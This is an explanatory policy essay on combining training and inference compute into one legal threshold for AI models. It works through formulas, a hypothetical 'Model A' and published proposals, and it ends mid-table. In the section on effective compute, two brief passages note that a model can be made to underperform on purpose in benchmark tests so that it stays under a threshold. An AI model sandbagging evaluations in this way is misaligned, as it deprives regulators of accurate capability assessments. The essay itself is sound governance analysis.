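# Combining Training and Inference Compute in One Regulatory Threshold

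## Training compute, inference compute and the existing legal thresholds

Several laws on artificial intelligence place duties only on the developers of the most capable models. Legislators have identified those models mostly by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A legal cutoff based on this number is called a *compute threshold*. Since about 2024, developers have also improved results by letting a trained model compute for longer on each problem, but the main thresholds do not count those operations. Some writers on AI policy therefore propose a single threshold that combines the two amounts.

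### Counting operations

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is an addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, it executes about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

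A large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists mainly of a long list of numbers called *parameters*. It reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. Running the finished model to get an answer is called *inference*.

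Two approximations cover most of the arithmetic. When a model with N parameters processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Training needs that same forward calculation, plus a backward calculation that works out how to change each parameter and costs about twice as much, or 4N. Over D training tokens this gives:

- training compute (C_T) ≈ 6 × N × D
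- inference compute per token ≈ 2 × N

Both formulas leave out the compute used to relate a text's tokens to one another, which is small for short texts and grows with length. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, N counts only the parameters in use.

A hypothetical "Model A" is trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and is *compute-optimal*, meaning that its developer split this budget between parameters and data to get the best predictions from it. A common rule of thumb puts the best split at about 20 training tokens per parameter. Then D = 20N, so 120N² = 10²⁴, and Model A has about 9 × 10¹⁰ parameters (90 billion) and 1.8 × 10¹² training tokens. Processing each token takes about 1.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so a reply of 1,000 tokens takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP.

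Developers often depart from this split. A developer who expects heavy use might train a model with half the parameters on twice the data. Training would take the same compute and each reply would take half as much, though the model would perhaps be slightly worse. So training compute alone does not determine how much compute a model needs to run.

### Inference per token, per reply, per task and over all users

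"Inference compute" can mean at least four different amounts, which differ by many orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten). The amounts below are for Model A. They are based on invented but plausible usage figures and count only the tokens that the model writes.

| Inference compute | Assumption | Model A |
|---|---|---|
| Per token | one token | 1.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP |
| Per reply | 1,000 tokens | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP |
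| Per task | 100 replies to the same problem | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP |
| Over all users (deployment compute, C_D) | 100 million replies a day for a year | 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The last amount is more than six times Model A's training compute, while the amount per task is about 50 million times smaller than the training run. Training takes 6N per token and inference takes 2N, so total inference compute overtakes training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens in use as it did in training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, draws the same distinction between a single request, which uses far less compute than a training run, and the running total for a widely used model, which can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude.

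These amounts are relevant to different risks. The quality of one answer depends on the compute spent on that task, not on how many other people are asking questions at the same moment. Deployment compute is closer to a measure of how many copies are running. That can matter too, since the law article points to cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns that would benefit from many copies running in parallel.

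### Why legislators chose training compute

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, begin their case for training compute thresholds with *scaling laws*, the regular relationships researchers have found between training compute and a model's prediction error. Models trained with more compute make smaller errors, and models that make smaller errors tend to have broader abilities. Broader abilities create more ways for people to do harm with a model and for the model to do harm by malfunctioning.

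The first of those links is much stronger than the others. The law article recounts that during the development of OpenAI's GPT-3, the smaller models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and then performance jumped well above chance at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. A regulator who knows a model's training compute knows roughly what class of model it is, but that isn't enough to know what it can do.

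The practical advantages probably mattered at least as much. A developer can calculate training compute before a run from the number of chips, their speed and how long they will run. On Heim and Koessler's figures, training Model A would take a week on about 5,300 A100 chips at full rated speed, and longer in practice because chips seldom reach that speed. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the developer's figure against its own records without seeing the model. By contrast, dangerous abilities can be tested only once there is a model, and the number of users is known only after release. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms without a specific exemption for them.

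Heim and Koessler add that the measure is hard to evade. With a given architecture and training algorithm, a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold gets a weaker, less worrying model. They acknowledge that models can still become more capable without more training compute. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires, and the law article cites estimates that nine months of such progress in language models is equivalent to doubling the training budget. Techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They therefore want the threshold to serve as an initial filter that shows the regulator where to look, and evaluations and risk assessments to determine which safeguards a developer must adopt.

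### Reasoning models and repeated sampling

The argument about dodging depends on a model's abilities being more or less settled when training ends. That became hard to assume after OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. o1 is a *reasoning model*: OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to train it to write out long intermediate working before it replies. Each token of working takes 2N operations, like any other token. If Model A wrote 30,000 tokens instead of 1,000, its reply would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, thirty times as much. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, reproduces the chart that OpenAI published with o1, in which the score on a difficult mathematics benchmark rises both with more reinforcement learning during training and with more inference compute on the task.

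*Repeated sampling*, which requires no new model, means giving a model the same problem many times and keeping the best answer. If Model A solved a certain programming problem in 2% of attempts, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Those attempts would use 1.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. In practice the gain is usually smaller, because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, and there is no gain on problems it never solves. The method also needs a way to pick out the correct answer, such as a test suite, a proof checker or, failing those, a vote among the answers. This fits Ord's view that extra inference helps most where a solution can be objectively verified, as in some mathematics and programming.

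The law article lists repeated sampling among the techniques available to users, so the person who decides how much inference compute a task uses may not be the developer who bears the legal duties.

Ord illustrates the consequence for regulation with a hypothetical model that happens to match Model A. He writes that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might use 10,000 times more inference compute and perform at the level of a model trained with 10²⁷. Nobody has measured this. The example draws on earlier work by the research group Epoch AI. In Ord's summary of that work, ten times more inference compute can improve performance as much as three to ten times more training compute, but the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. A factor of 10,000 is four orders of magnitude, which is at or beyond the end of that range. Ord replies that companies are extending this range, and notes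 that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. But o3 and o1-mini are different models, so the comparison does not show that any single model keeps improving across a 10,000-fold increase.

The cost of inference limits the problem but doesn't remove it. At 10,000 times the usual inference compute per task, the same chips can serve only one ten-thousandth as many tasks, so no company would offer that to ordinary users by default. But someone who wants help with a biological weapon may need only a few very good answers. Ord makes this point about stolen models, and it applies equally to models whose weights (parameters) anyone can download.

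Even so, Ord would not scrap training thresholds. Models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will most likely still exceed the threshold. The problem is with models below the threshold, which may perform like models above it on some tasks if the user is willing to pay for more inference.

### The thresholds at the end of 2026

In the European Union, the AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models, a model above the threshold is presumed to match the capabilities of the most advanced models, and therefore to pose "systemic risk", unless its provider can persuade the Commission otherwise. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact warrant it. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold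 when technology makes this necessary, but the FAQ still gave 10²⁵ in April 2026. The EU amended the Act in June 2026. *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026) mentions later deadlines and new prohibitions among the changes, but nothing about compute. Because it is a short news report, the omission is weak evidence that the threshold stayed the same.

California's threshold is ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies this definition almost word for word, as the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business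 law* (2026) shows. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

According to the law article, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the world's first operational compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order when he took office.

| Rule | Threshold | Main consequences | Status |
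|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | more than 10²⁵ FLOP, cumulative | notice to the Commission within two weeks; model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | applies since 2 August 2025; figure last confirmed April 2026 |
| California SB 53 | more than 10²⁶ operations | transparency report for each new model; published safety framework if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | approved 29 September 2025 |
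| New York RAISE Act | more than 10²⁶ operations | much as in California, with incident reports due within 72 hours | takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | more than 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | reports to the federal government on training, security and safety tests | revoked by Executive Order 14148 |

None of these rules counts the compute a model uses to answer users. (Some inference happens during development, such as when one model writes training data for another, and the EU rules count part of that as training.) Model A's training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP, the Commission's rough guide to what counts as a general-purpose model, but it is only a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold and a hundredth of the two state thresholds. If Ord's illustration held, 10,000 times more inference compute would raise Model A to the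 level of a model trained with ten times California's threshold, yet its developer would have no additional obligations under California's law. The Commission could still designate it as a systemic-risk model if it noticed the improvement.

The California Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether and how to update the definition of a frontier model, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute does well on all three criteria. Inference compute seems to do much worse, because a developer cannot know before training how long its customers will let the model run and, according to the law article, developers rarely publish the data needed to estimate inference compute.

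A combined trigger would take a model's training compute, adjust it upwards for the inference compute used with the model, and compare the result, its *effective compute*, with a threshold such as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Adding the two counts would barely change the total for a single task, because a reply from Model A that uses 10,000 times the normal compute still comes to only about two millionths of its training compute. The trigger therefore needs a rate for converting inference compute into training compute. The main questions are whether that rate can be measured accurately enough and stays stable for long enough to be written into a statute, and whether some simpler rule would cover the same models.

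## Ways to combine the two quantities in one formula

A combined trigger has to turn a model's training and inference compute into one number. The obvious way is to add them, with a weight on the inference compute. Another way is to multiply training compute by a factor that grows with inference compute, which is effectively what the most detailed published proposal does. A legislator could also leave training compute as it is and use it to set how much inference should trigger a report to the regulator. These approaches give very different results for Model A, the hypothetical model with 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute.

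### Adding inference compute to training compute

In a weighted sum, effective compute (C_eff) is

C_eff = C_T + w × i

where i is inference compute and w is a weight that the law would fix. If i is the compute for one reply, about 10¹⁴ FLOP for a short one from Model A, only a weight in the billions would make it count for anything.

The correct weight follows from the trade-off between the two kinds of compute. All the combinations of training and inference compute that reach the same score on some test form an *iso-performance curve*. Suppose that this curve is a power law, so that every tenfold increase in inference compute saves the same number of OOM of training compute. That number is the *exchange rate* (r), and the equation of the curve is

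C_T × iʳ = constant

Taking logarithms and differentiating gives dC_T / C_T = −r × di / i. One additional FLOP of inference therefore replaces r × C_T / i FLOP of training. In the weighted sum, one additional FLOP of inference counts as w FLOP of training. The sum matches the curve only where

w = r × C_T / i

A plausible value for r is 0.7. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reproduces a chart in which ten times more samples helped a model as much as five times more training compute, and the base-10 logarithm of 5 is about 0.7. Other experiments give different values. With r = 0.7 and i = 10¹⁴ FLOP, enough for about 550 tokens from Model A, w is 7 × 10⁹.

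The formula for w contains both C_T and i, so no constant value of w can stay correct for long. In compute-optimal models, the compute per token grows with the square root of training compute. For a 550-token reply, the correct weight is then 7 × 10⁸ for a model trained with 10²² FLOP and 7 × 10¹⁰ for a model trained with 10²⁶. A fixed weight would therefore be strictest on small models, which legislators worry about least. If a statute set w at 7 × 10⁹, for example, one such reply from the small model would count as seven times its training compute, while a reply of the same length from the large model would add only 7% to its training compute.

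A fixed weight also fails for a single model when the amount of inference changes. The table below gives Model A's effective compute under the weighted sum and under the power law that the weight came from. In the table, 10¹⁴ FLOP is the ordinary amount of inference, at which the power law makes no adjustment.

| Inference compute per task | Weighted sum, w = 7 × 10⁹ | Power law, r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
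| 10¹⁴ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 8.0 × 10²⁴ | 5.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 7.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 7.0 × 10²⁷ | 6.3 × 10²⁶ |

At 10,000 times the ordinary amount, the weighted sum is eleven times too high. The real error is probably larger, because the power-law column assumes that the returns to inference never run out.

### Adding all the compute spent on users

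The sum looks more natural if the inference term is deployment compute (C_D). Training and deployment compute are often similar in size, so the weight can be 1.

According to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once put the company's output at about 100 billion tokens a day. The earlier example assumed the same traffic for Model A, whose training and deployment compute would total 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP after a year, below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. If the count continued past the first year, Model A would cross the threshold after about sixteen months. With three times the traffic, or 1.1 × 10¹⁴ tokens a year, it would cross in less than six months, and a year of deployment alone would use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

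A model's answers do not improve just because it becomes popular. Popularity may be a good reason to regulate a model, but regulators can count users directly. The AI Act already lets the Commission do this when it decides whether to designate a model. Heim and Koessler note that the Act presumes a model has a high impact on the EU market once it has 10,000 registered business users there.

Another reason to doubt that such a sum would add much is Epoch AI's argument that developers should use roughly similar amounts of compute to train a model and to run it. For example, a developer might use 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. If one order of magnitude of training compute can replace one order of magnitude of inference compute, the developer could instead use 10 units on each. Users would get equally good answers, and total compute would fall from 101 units to 20.

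The general result takes a few lines. Let T be training compute and I total inference compute, and suppose that β OOM of the first can replace α OOM of the second. Then every pair (10^(−βt) × T, 10^(αt) × I), for any number t, gives users the same performance. If T and I are already the cheapest pair, the total cost must be at its minimum at t = 0, so its derivative there must be zero. This gives

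α × I = β × T

The exchange rate r is β / α, the training compute saved per order of magnitude of inference compute, so the result is I = r × T. At r = 1, the developer uses equal amounts of compute for training and inference, and at r = 0.5, it uses half as much for inference as for training.

If a developer's inference compute is r times its training compute, C_T, the sum of the two is (1 + r) × C_T. The sum is 0.3 orders of magnitude above training compute if r = 1 and 0.23 if r = 0.7, so small errors in r hardly matter. One amount would exceed the other tenfold only if r were below 0.1 or above 10, and the evidence that Epoch AI reviewed does not support such values. A threshold of 10²⁵ on the sum would therefore cover nearly the same models as a threshold of about 5 × 10²⁴ on training compute alone, and the training threshold would be much easier to administer.

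The sum makes a difference only for models whose developers misjudged demand or could not shift more work from inference to training. Epoch AI acknowledges both possibilities. Model A with 100 billion tokens a day is such a case, because its inference compute is more than six times its training compute. At r = 1, its developer could have used about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training and the same for inference. The resulting model would outperform Model A at any given amount of inference. But its total would be a third lower, at 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 7.6 × 10²⁴, so the sum would rank the more capable model below Model A.

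### Multiplying training compute by a factor for inference

A formula that follows the power law has to add logarithms instead of FLOP:

log C_eff = log C_T + min(S, r × log(i / i_0))

The logarithms are to base 10, so each term is a number of OOM, and i is now the inference compute spent on one task. The *reference inference compute* (i_0) is the amount the law treats as normal. When i equals i_0, the logarithm of their ratio is zero, so effective compute equals training compute. Each tenfold increase in i above i_0 adds r OOM to effective compute, until the adjustment reaches the cap set by "min". That cap is the *span* (S), the most training compute, in OOM, that extra inference can replace. Without logarithms, the formula multiplies C_T by (i / i_0)ʳ, up to a factor of 10^S. A statute would also need to keep the adjustment from falling below zero, or a developer could push effective compute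 below training compute by keeping the model's replies very short.

The Model A example uses illustrative values of i_0 = 10¹⁴ FLOP, r = 0.7 and S = 2. A reasoning reply of 30,000 tokens uses 55 times the reference amount. This adds 1.2 OOM, which raises effective compute to 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU threshold. At 10,000 times the reference amount, the exchange rate alone would add 2.8 OOM, but the cap limits this to 2. Effective compute is then exactly 10²⁶ FLOP, and California's law does not cover Model A because it applies only above that figure.

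These results depend heavily on r. At r = 1, Model A reaches 10²⁵ with a reply of about 5,500 tokens. At r = 0.7 it needs about 15,000 tokens, and at r = 0.5 about 55,000. If the model normally wrote 10,000 tokens, a modest error in the measured value of r would change whether its developer had to comply.

The span also determines which models the law could ever cover. A model whose training compute is more than S orders of magnitude below the threshold cannot cross it, however long it runs. With S = 2, the EU threshold could cover models trained with as little as 10²³ FLOP, and with S = 3, as little as 10²². Every developer with a model above that minimum would have to track inference compute, even if few models ever crossed the threshold.

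The case for having some cap is strong. An Epoch AI essay on the economics of running many copies of one model uses an uncapped power law in which output is proportional to I × T^c. The exponent c is the number of OOM of inference that one OOM of training can replace, so it is the inverse of r. Epoch AI puts it at around 1, "though with substantial uncertainty". The formula follows from assuming that twice as much inference by the same model produces twice as much output, and that the trade-off has the same slope everywhere. Epoch AI concedes that the second assumption cannot hold indefinitely. If it did, with enough chips a model could produce tokens using less than one FLOP each, which is impossible. In practice, the trade-off usually lasts for a few orders of magnitude.

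Copying Epoch AI's equation into a law on capability would be a mistake, though. "Output" in the equation means a quantity, such as lines of code of a given standard, and I is the total inference compute over all copies. Running twice as many copies doubles the output without improving any single answer. If the multiplicative formula used total inference instead of inference per task, it would again depend on a model's popularity.

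Another argument for a cap comes from *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025), which analyses what happens when a model answers the same problems many times. Suppose there are two problems with two possible answers each, and the model is right 60% of the time on one and 40% on the other. With one attempt at each, it averages 50%. If a perfect checker picks out correct answers, ten attempts at each problem raise the average to more than 99%. If a majority vote decides the answer, more attempts push accuracy towards 100% on the first problem and zero on the second, and the average stays at 50%.

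Training compute and inference compute are the same in both cases, so no formula that contains only those two amounts can be right about both, whatever the values of r and S. A legislator would have to choose between a cap that suits tasks with a good checker and a cap that suits tasks without one.

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues nevertheless think it prudent to include inference in any measure of performance. They warn that policymakers who leave it out may underestimate what a model can do in practice. The measure that they suggest is a weighted sum of logarithms:

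C_OOM = a × log(C_tr) + b × log(C_inf)

Here C_tr is training compute, C_inf is inference compute, and a and b are weights. The paper assigns no values to the weights and calls the measure "straightforward, albeit imperfect". The measure resembles the multiplicative formula with r = b / a, but has no cap or reference amount.

Without the reference amount, scores cannot be compared with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. With a = 1 and b = 0.7, for example, Model A scores 33.8 for an ordinary 550-token reply. The legislator would need a new threshold on the new scale. One natural choice is about 35.2, the score of a compute-optimal model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP that also writes 550 tokens. Model A would reach this threshold with 85 times its ordinary inference compute, compared with 27 times under the multiplicative formula with the same exchange rate.

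The gap arises because the larger model has more parameters, so its 550 tokens take 3.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP instead of 10¹⁴. This raises the score that Model A has to match. Even people who agree on r could therefore disagree by a factor of three about how much inference makes Model A equivalent to a model at the EU threshold, depending on whether they use the same reference amount for all models or one that grows with the model.

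### A detailed proposal for the EU and US thresholds

Pistillo and Villalobos appear to have made the most explicit attempt to turn this kind of formula into a legal rule. Writing around the end of 2024, when Executive Order 14110 was still in force, they discuss techniques that let a developer build a more capable model without crossing a training compute threshold. Besides inference, these include extensive fine-tuning, reusing an existing model to train a new one, and enlarging a model that is already trained. They generally propose accounting for the training compute that each technique saves. For reused models, for example, they suggest thresholds ten times lower. This approach is hardest to apply to inference, because the saving depends on how someone runs the finished model.

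Their rule for inference starts from a baseline. Because of the square-root relationship between training compute and compute per token, a model's training compute implies a "compute-optimal" level of inference compute, which they put at around 10¹¹ FLOP for a model trained with 10²⁴. They treat anything above that level as excess, and convert the excess into training compute at these rates:

| Type of capability | Inference above the baseline | Training compute saved |
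|---|---|---|
| General | 2–3 OOM | about 2 OOM |
| Mathematics and coding | 5–6 OOM | 3–4 OOM |

For general capabilities, the gains usually level off after that point. A model would count as over the threshold if its training compute plus the converted excess, both in orders of magnitude, exceeded it.

In the multiplicative formula, S is about 2 and r is between roughly 0.7 and 1 for general capabilities. For mathematics and coding, S is 3 to 4 and r is between 0.5 and 0.8. A general-purpose model can do both kinds of task, so it would have two values of effective compute. Pistillo and Villalobos do not settle which value should determine its legal status.

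The rates come from a review that Villalobos co-wrote for Epoch AI in 2023, before the release of o1. According to the review, current estimates of compute savings rest on experiments that were not designed to measure them.

Pistillo and Villalobos give an example they call purely illustrative. A developer has a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and uses 10¹⁵ FLOP of inference compute instead of 10¹¹. They describe this as an excess of 3 orders of magnitude, equivalent to about 2 orders of magnitude of training compute. The total is 10²⁶ FLOP, so the model crosses the EU threshold.

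The step from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵ is 4 OOM, not 3. This looks like a slip, because the same section earlier correctly gives the increase from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁴ as 3 OOM. The correction makes no difference for general capabilities, since the gains have levelled off by then and the total is still 10²⁶. For mathematics and coding, 4 OOM at the stated rates would save between 2 and 3.2 OOM. The total could then be as high as 1.6 × 10²⁷, and the model would cross the US threshold of 10²⁶ as well.

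The units are a more serious problem. Pistillo and Villalobos define inference compute as the compute for one user request, but their baseline of 10¹¹ FLOP is roughly what a model of this size needs for a single token. An ordinary 1,000-token reply from Model A is slightly more than 3 OOM above that baseline, and even a 100-token reply is more than 2 OOM above it. On a literal reading of the rule, Model A would receive the full 2 OOM of credit for either reply, which would put its effective compute at 10²⁶ FLOP without long reasoning or repeated sampling. Almost every compute-optimal model with more than 10²³ FLOP of training compute would cross the EU threshold with its first paragraph-length reply.

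They can't have intended that. The rule should instead compare a request with an ordinary request, so that 1,000 attempts at a problem count as 3 OOM more than one attempt. This fits the two charts they reproduce as evidence, which both show the effect of repeated sampling. In those charts, the number of samples is what matters, and the length of each reply cancels out. For Model A, an excess of 3 OOM would then mean about 10¹⁷ FLOP per task, a hundred times more than the 10¹⁵ in the example. But the repaired rule needs a definition of an ordinary request, which the square-root relationship can't provide.

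Pistillo and Villalobos raise two doubts about their own rule. First, developers may have little reason to exploit the loophole, because doing so makes every use of the model more expensive. Second, the rule may be hard to enforce in mathematics and coding. If inference can save 3 to 4 orders of magnitude of training compute, a US threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could apply to models trained with only 10²² or 10²³ FLOP. They counted hundreds of models already above 10²³ FLOP and even more above 10²², too many for a regulator to monitor how people run each one. The EU threshold is ten times lower, so the rule would reach models trained with a tenth as much compute. Together, these doubts suggest that regulators would have to monitor hundreds of models to find perhaps only a few cases of heavy inference.

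### Comparing inference with the model's own training run

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, combines the two quantities without an exchange rate. He begins with the broad idea of counting all the compute used in a model's development and deployment, which is the unweighted sum. He then suggests, more specifically, that cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, which run the chips that closed models operate on, could track large amounts of inference. They would detect when the total passed some level above the model's own training compute. Unless the user was authorised or trusted, the cloud company would report the use, and the regulator could investigate whether the use was dangerous.

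Caputo does not set the trigger's level, so suppose it equals the training compute. A customer of Model A would then have to use 10²⁴ FLOP to set it off, enough for 5.5 trillion tokens. A cloud company would almost certainly notice a customer using that much compute. Somebody who ran ten thousand copies of a model for a large cyberattack or a research programme might well reach that level.

But Caputo's trigger would not detect somebody who wanted one exceptionally good answer. Even if Model A used 10,000 times the usual compute on a single problem, it would use only about two millionths of the amount that would lead to a report. The trigger therefore does almost nothing to address Ord's worry. Caputo concedes that the approach may not work if people can obtain dangerous capabilities without extraordinary amounts of compute.

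The result also depends on whose inference the cloud company adds up. If it combined all customers' inference, Model A would set off the trigger after 55 days at 100 billion tokens a day, and every successful model would soon do the same. If it counted each customer separately, a customer could avoid the trigger by spreading the work over several accounts or providers.

Measuring inference against a model's own training compute creates another difficulty. For a compute-optimal model trained with 10²² FLOP, inference uses as much compute as training did after about 550 billion tokens, a tenth of what Model A needs. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP needs 55 trillion. Customers of weak models would therefore be reported long before customers of the strongest ones. A minimum level of training compute would solve this, but it would exempt the smaller models that a combined trigger is meant to cover.

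Caputo recognises that his system would be more intrusive than a training threshold, because a regulator would need to learn what the customer was doing. He seems to regard it as something to develop in case risks rise sharply. Its main advantage over the other approaches is that it targets the person who uses the compute, whereas a weighted sum or a multiplicative formula could impose new duties on a developer because of something a customer did.

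### Work published in 2026

More recent work has mostly moved towards monitoring inference directly, although the surveys below do not cover everything. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds that the United Kingdom's emerging non-statutory code, like the EU and US rules, does not address inference. He agrees with Pistillo and Villalobos that inference is a loophole, and suggests that repeated sampling or longer reasoning might let a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP do what would otherwise require 10²⁶. This is the same 2 OOM reduction in training compute, and he does not offer a new measurement of it.

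Like Heim and Koessler, Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first screen, but he would add separate controls on the use of models. He assesses twenty possible mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement. Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products, but he rates none as adequate against a government that runs a model itself and wants to evade the controls. His analysis also applies to Caputo's plan. A company that rents out chips for training deals with a few large, identifiable customers, while a company that serves a model handles huge numbers of small requests, many from other software. Ansari also considers the threat of one user posing as many and dividing requests between them.

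Ansari also cites Watson, who wants regulators to weigh several sources of capability together instead of relying on compute. A score that did this could include inference, but it would also need a weight for every other source.

Proposals for international agreements have so far taken a different approach. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which specify numerical thresholds. These apply to training compute, to compute used for further training after the main run, or to the speed of a computing cluster in FLOP per second. None applies specifically to inference compute. However, a limit on speed covers both training and inference, because a chip has the same maximum speed for either, and no one has to decide how much of one is worth how much of the other. One proposal would regulate clusters above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. A cluster running Model A at that speed could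 produce about 550,000 tokens a second. The drawback of a speed limit is that it applies to the owner of the hardware and reveals little about which model is dangerous.

### Effective compute as a legal metric

The term "effective compute" already had a different meaning before anyone tried to adjust training compute for inference. Heim and Koessler use it for training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a model has four times the effective compute of GPT-4, matching its performance with GPT-4's algorithms would have taken four times GPT-4's training compute. Heim and Koessler considered effective compute as a possible legal metric and advised against it for the time being. Most of their reasons apply at least as strongly to an adjustment for inference.

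Effective compute is always relative to some measure of performance, and researchers disagree on which measure to use. One option is test loss, the model's prediction error on text it has not seen. Heim and Koessler note that test loss changes smoothly with compute and is fairly easy to check, but is a poor indicator of a model's effect on the world. Benchmarks of practical abilities are more informative, but scores can jump, and a company can make its model underperform on purpose.

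Test loss isn't really usable for an inference adjustment, because it measures how well a model predicts the next token of an existing text and does not improve when the model works through a problem at length or tries it a hundred times. Anyone measuring r therefore has to use benchmarks, with all their weaknesses. Heim and Koessler also point out that there is no agreement on which prompting techniques a tester should allow, including whether the model may write out its reasoning. This adds noise in their setting, but a formula for inference compute requires measuring the effect of longer reasoning.

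Legislators could avoid testing each model by writing fixed values of r, S and i_0 into the statute. A developer would then need to know only training compute and inference compute, and two developers with the same figures would get the same result. The formula would be less accurate, however, because a model that gains nothing from longer reasoning would count as heavily as one that gains a great deal.

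If a regulator instead measured each model's exchange rate between training and inference compute, effective compute would follow actual performance more closely. But nobody could know the rate before training, and outsiders would need access to the model to verify it. A developer could also stay under the threshold by making the model perform badly in tests when it reasons for a long time. Measuring the rate already requires the regulator to run capability evaluations, and it is not clear why it should convert the results back into FLOP.

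Heim and Koessler describe effective compute as highly promising and want researchers to develop standard ways of measuring it, perhaps with an agreed set of benchmarks. Until then, they think it is most suitable for use inside AI companies, which have the necessary data and can use it to decide when a model is due for more safety tests.

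## Choosing and measuring the inference term

The multiplicative formula needs two amounts of inference compute, the amount a model uses (i) and the reference amount the law treats as normal (i_0). For Model A, both have so far been convenient assumptions. A statute would have to define them so that two companies with the same logs get the same figures and someone can check those figures.

### Five amounts a regulator could count

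| Amount | Relation to capability | Who knows it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per token | reflects only the model's size and design | developer | before training |
| Compute per reply | rises with longer reasoning; misses work spread over many replies | company that runs the model | after the reply |
| Compute per completed task | closest to what experiments on r measure | user or builder of the application | after the task |
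| Highest setting a provider offers | shows how far the product goes by itself; misses what users add | provider | at release |
| Deployment compute (C_D) | reflects the number of users more than the quality of answers | each company that runs the model, for its own customers | at the end of the period |

Compute per token is a poor measure of i because it is roughly the same whether Model A writes one line or reasons for an hour.

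Compute per reply rises when a model reasons for longer, but it doesn't count most of the work of an *agent*. An agent is a model that a program calls repeatedly, each time passing back the result of the model's last action, such as the output of a test or the contents of a file. It can work for hours without writing a long reply.

Compute per task fits the formula best, because experiments on the exchange rate compare a score with the compute used on each problem. Outside a benchmark, though, tasks have no agreed boundaries, and the company that runs the model often can't tell which requests belong to the same task. Counting only completed tasks is also a mistake, because it leaves out the compute that agents use on tasks they abandon.

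The highest setting is much easier to determine. Google's Gemini 3 models, for example, have a parameter with four levels of thinking, according to Ansari. A developer can measure the top level before release, and customers' behaviour doesn't change the result. But the setting limits the compute for each request, not a customer's total use. Ansari reports that Anthropic lets Tier 4 customers send up to 10 million input tokens a minute. For a model of Model A's size, that would take 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a minute, as much as 10,000 ordinary replies.

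The regulator must also choose between average and maximum inference compute per task. Ord points out that users can adjust inference to the task, perhaps using 1,000 times more on a hard mathematics problem than on a simple one. Suppose one task in 10,000 uses 1,000 times the reference amount and the rest use the reference amount. The average rises by only 10%, which at r = 0.7 raises effective compute by 7%. If the law counted the maximum, effective compute would rise a hundredfold, the most that a span of 2 OOM allows. The maximum is more relevant to users who want a few exceptionally good answers, but it also lets one unusual customer determine a model's legal status.

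### Baselines for ordinary inference

The choice of i_0 matters about as much. The table below applies four baselines to the same 30,000-token reasoning reply from Model A, with r = 0.7 and S = 2 as before. The reply lengths in the middle rows and the budget in the last row are assumptions.

| Baseline | i_0 for Model A | i / i_0 | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compute-optimal forward pass (one token) | 1.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP | 30,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ (capped) |
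| Typical reply of 1,000 tokens | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 30 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
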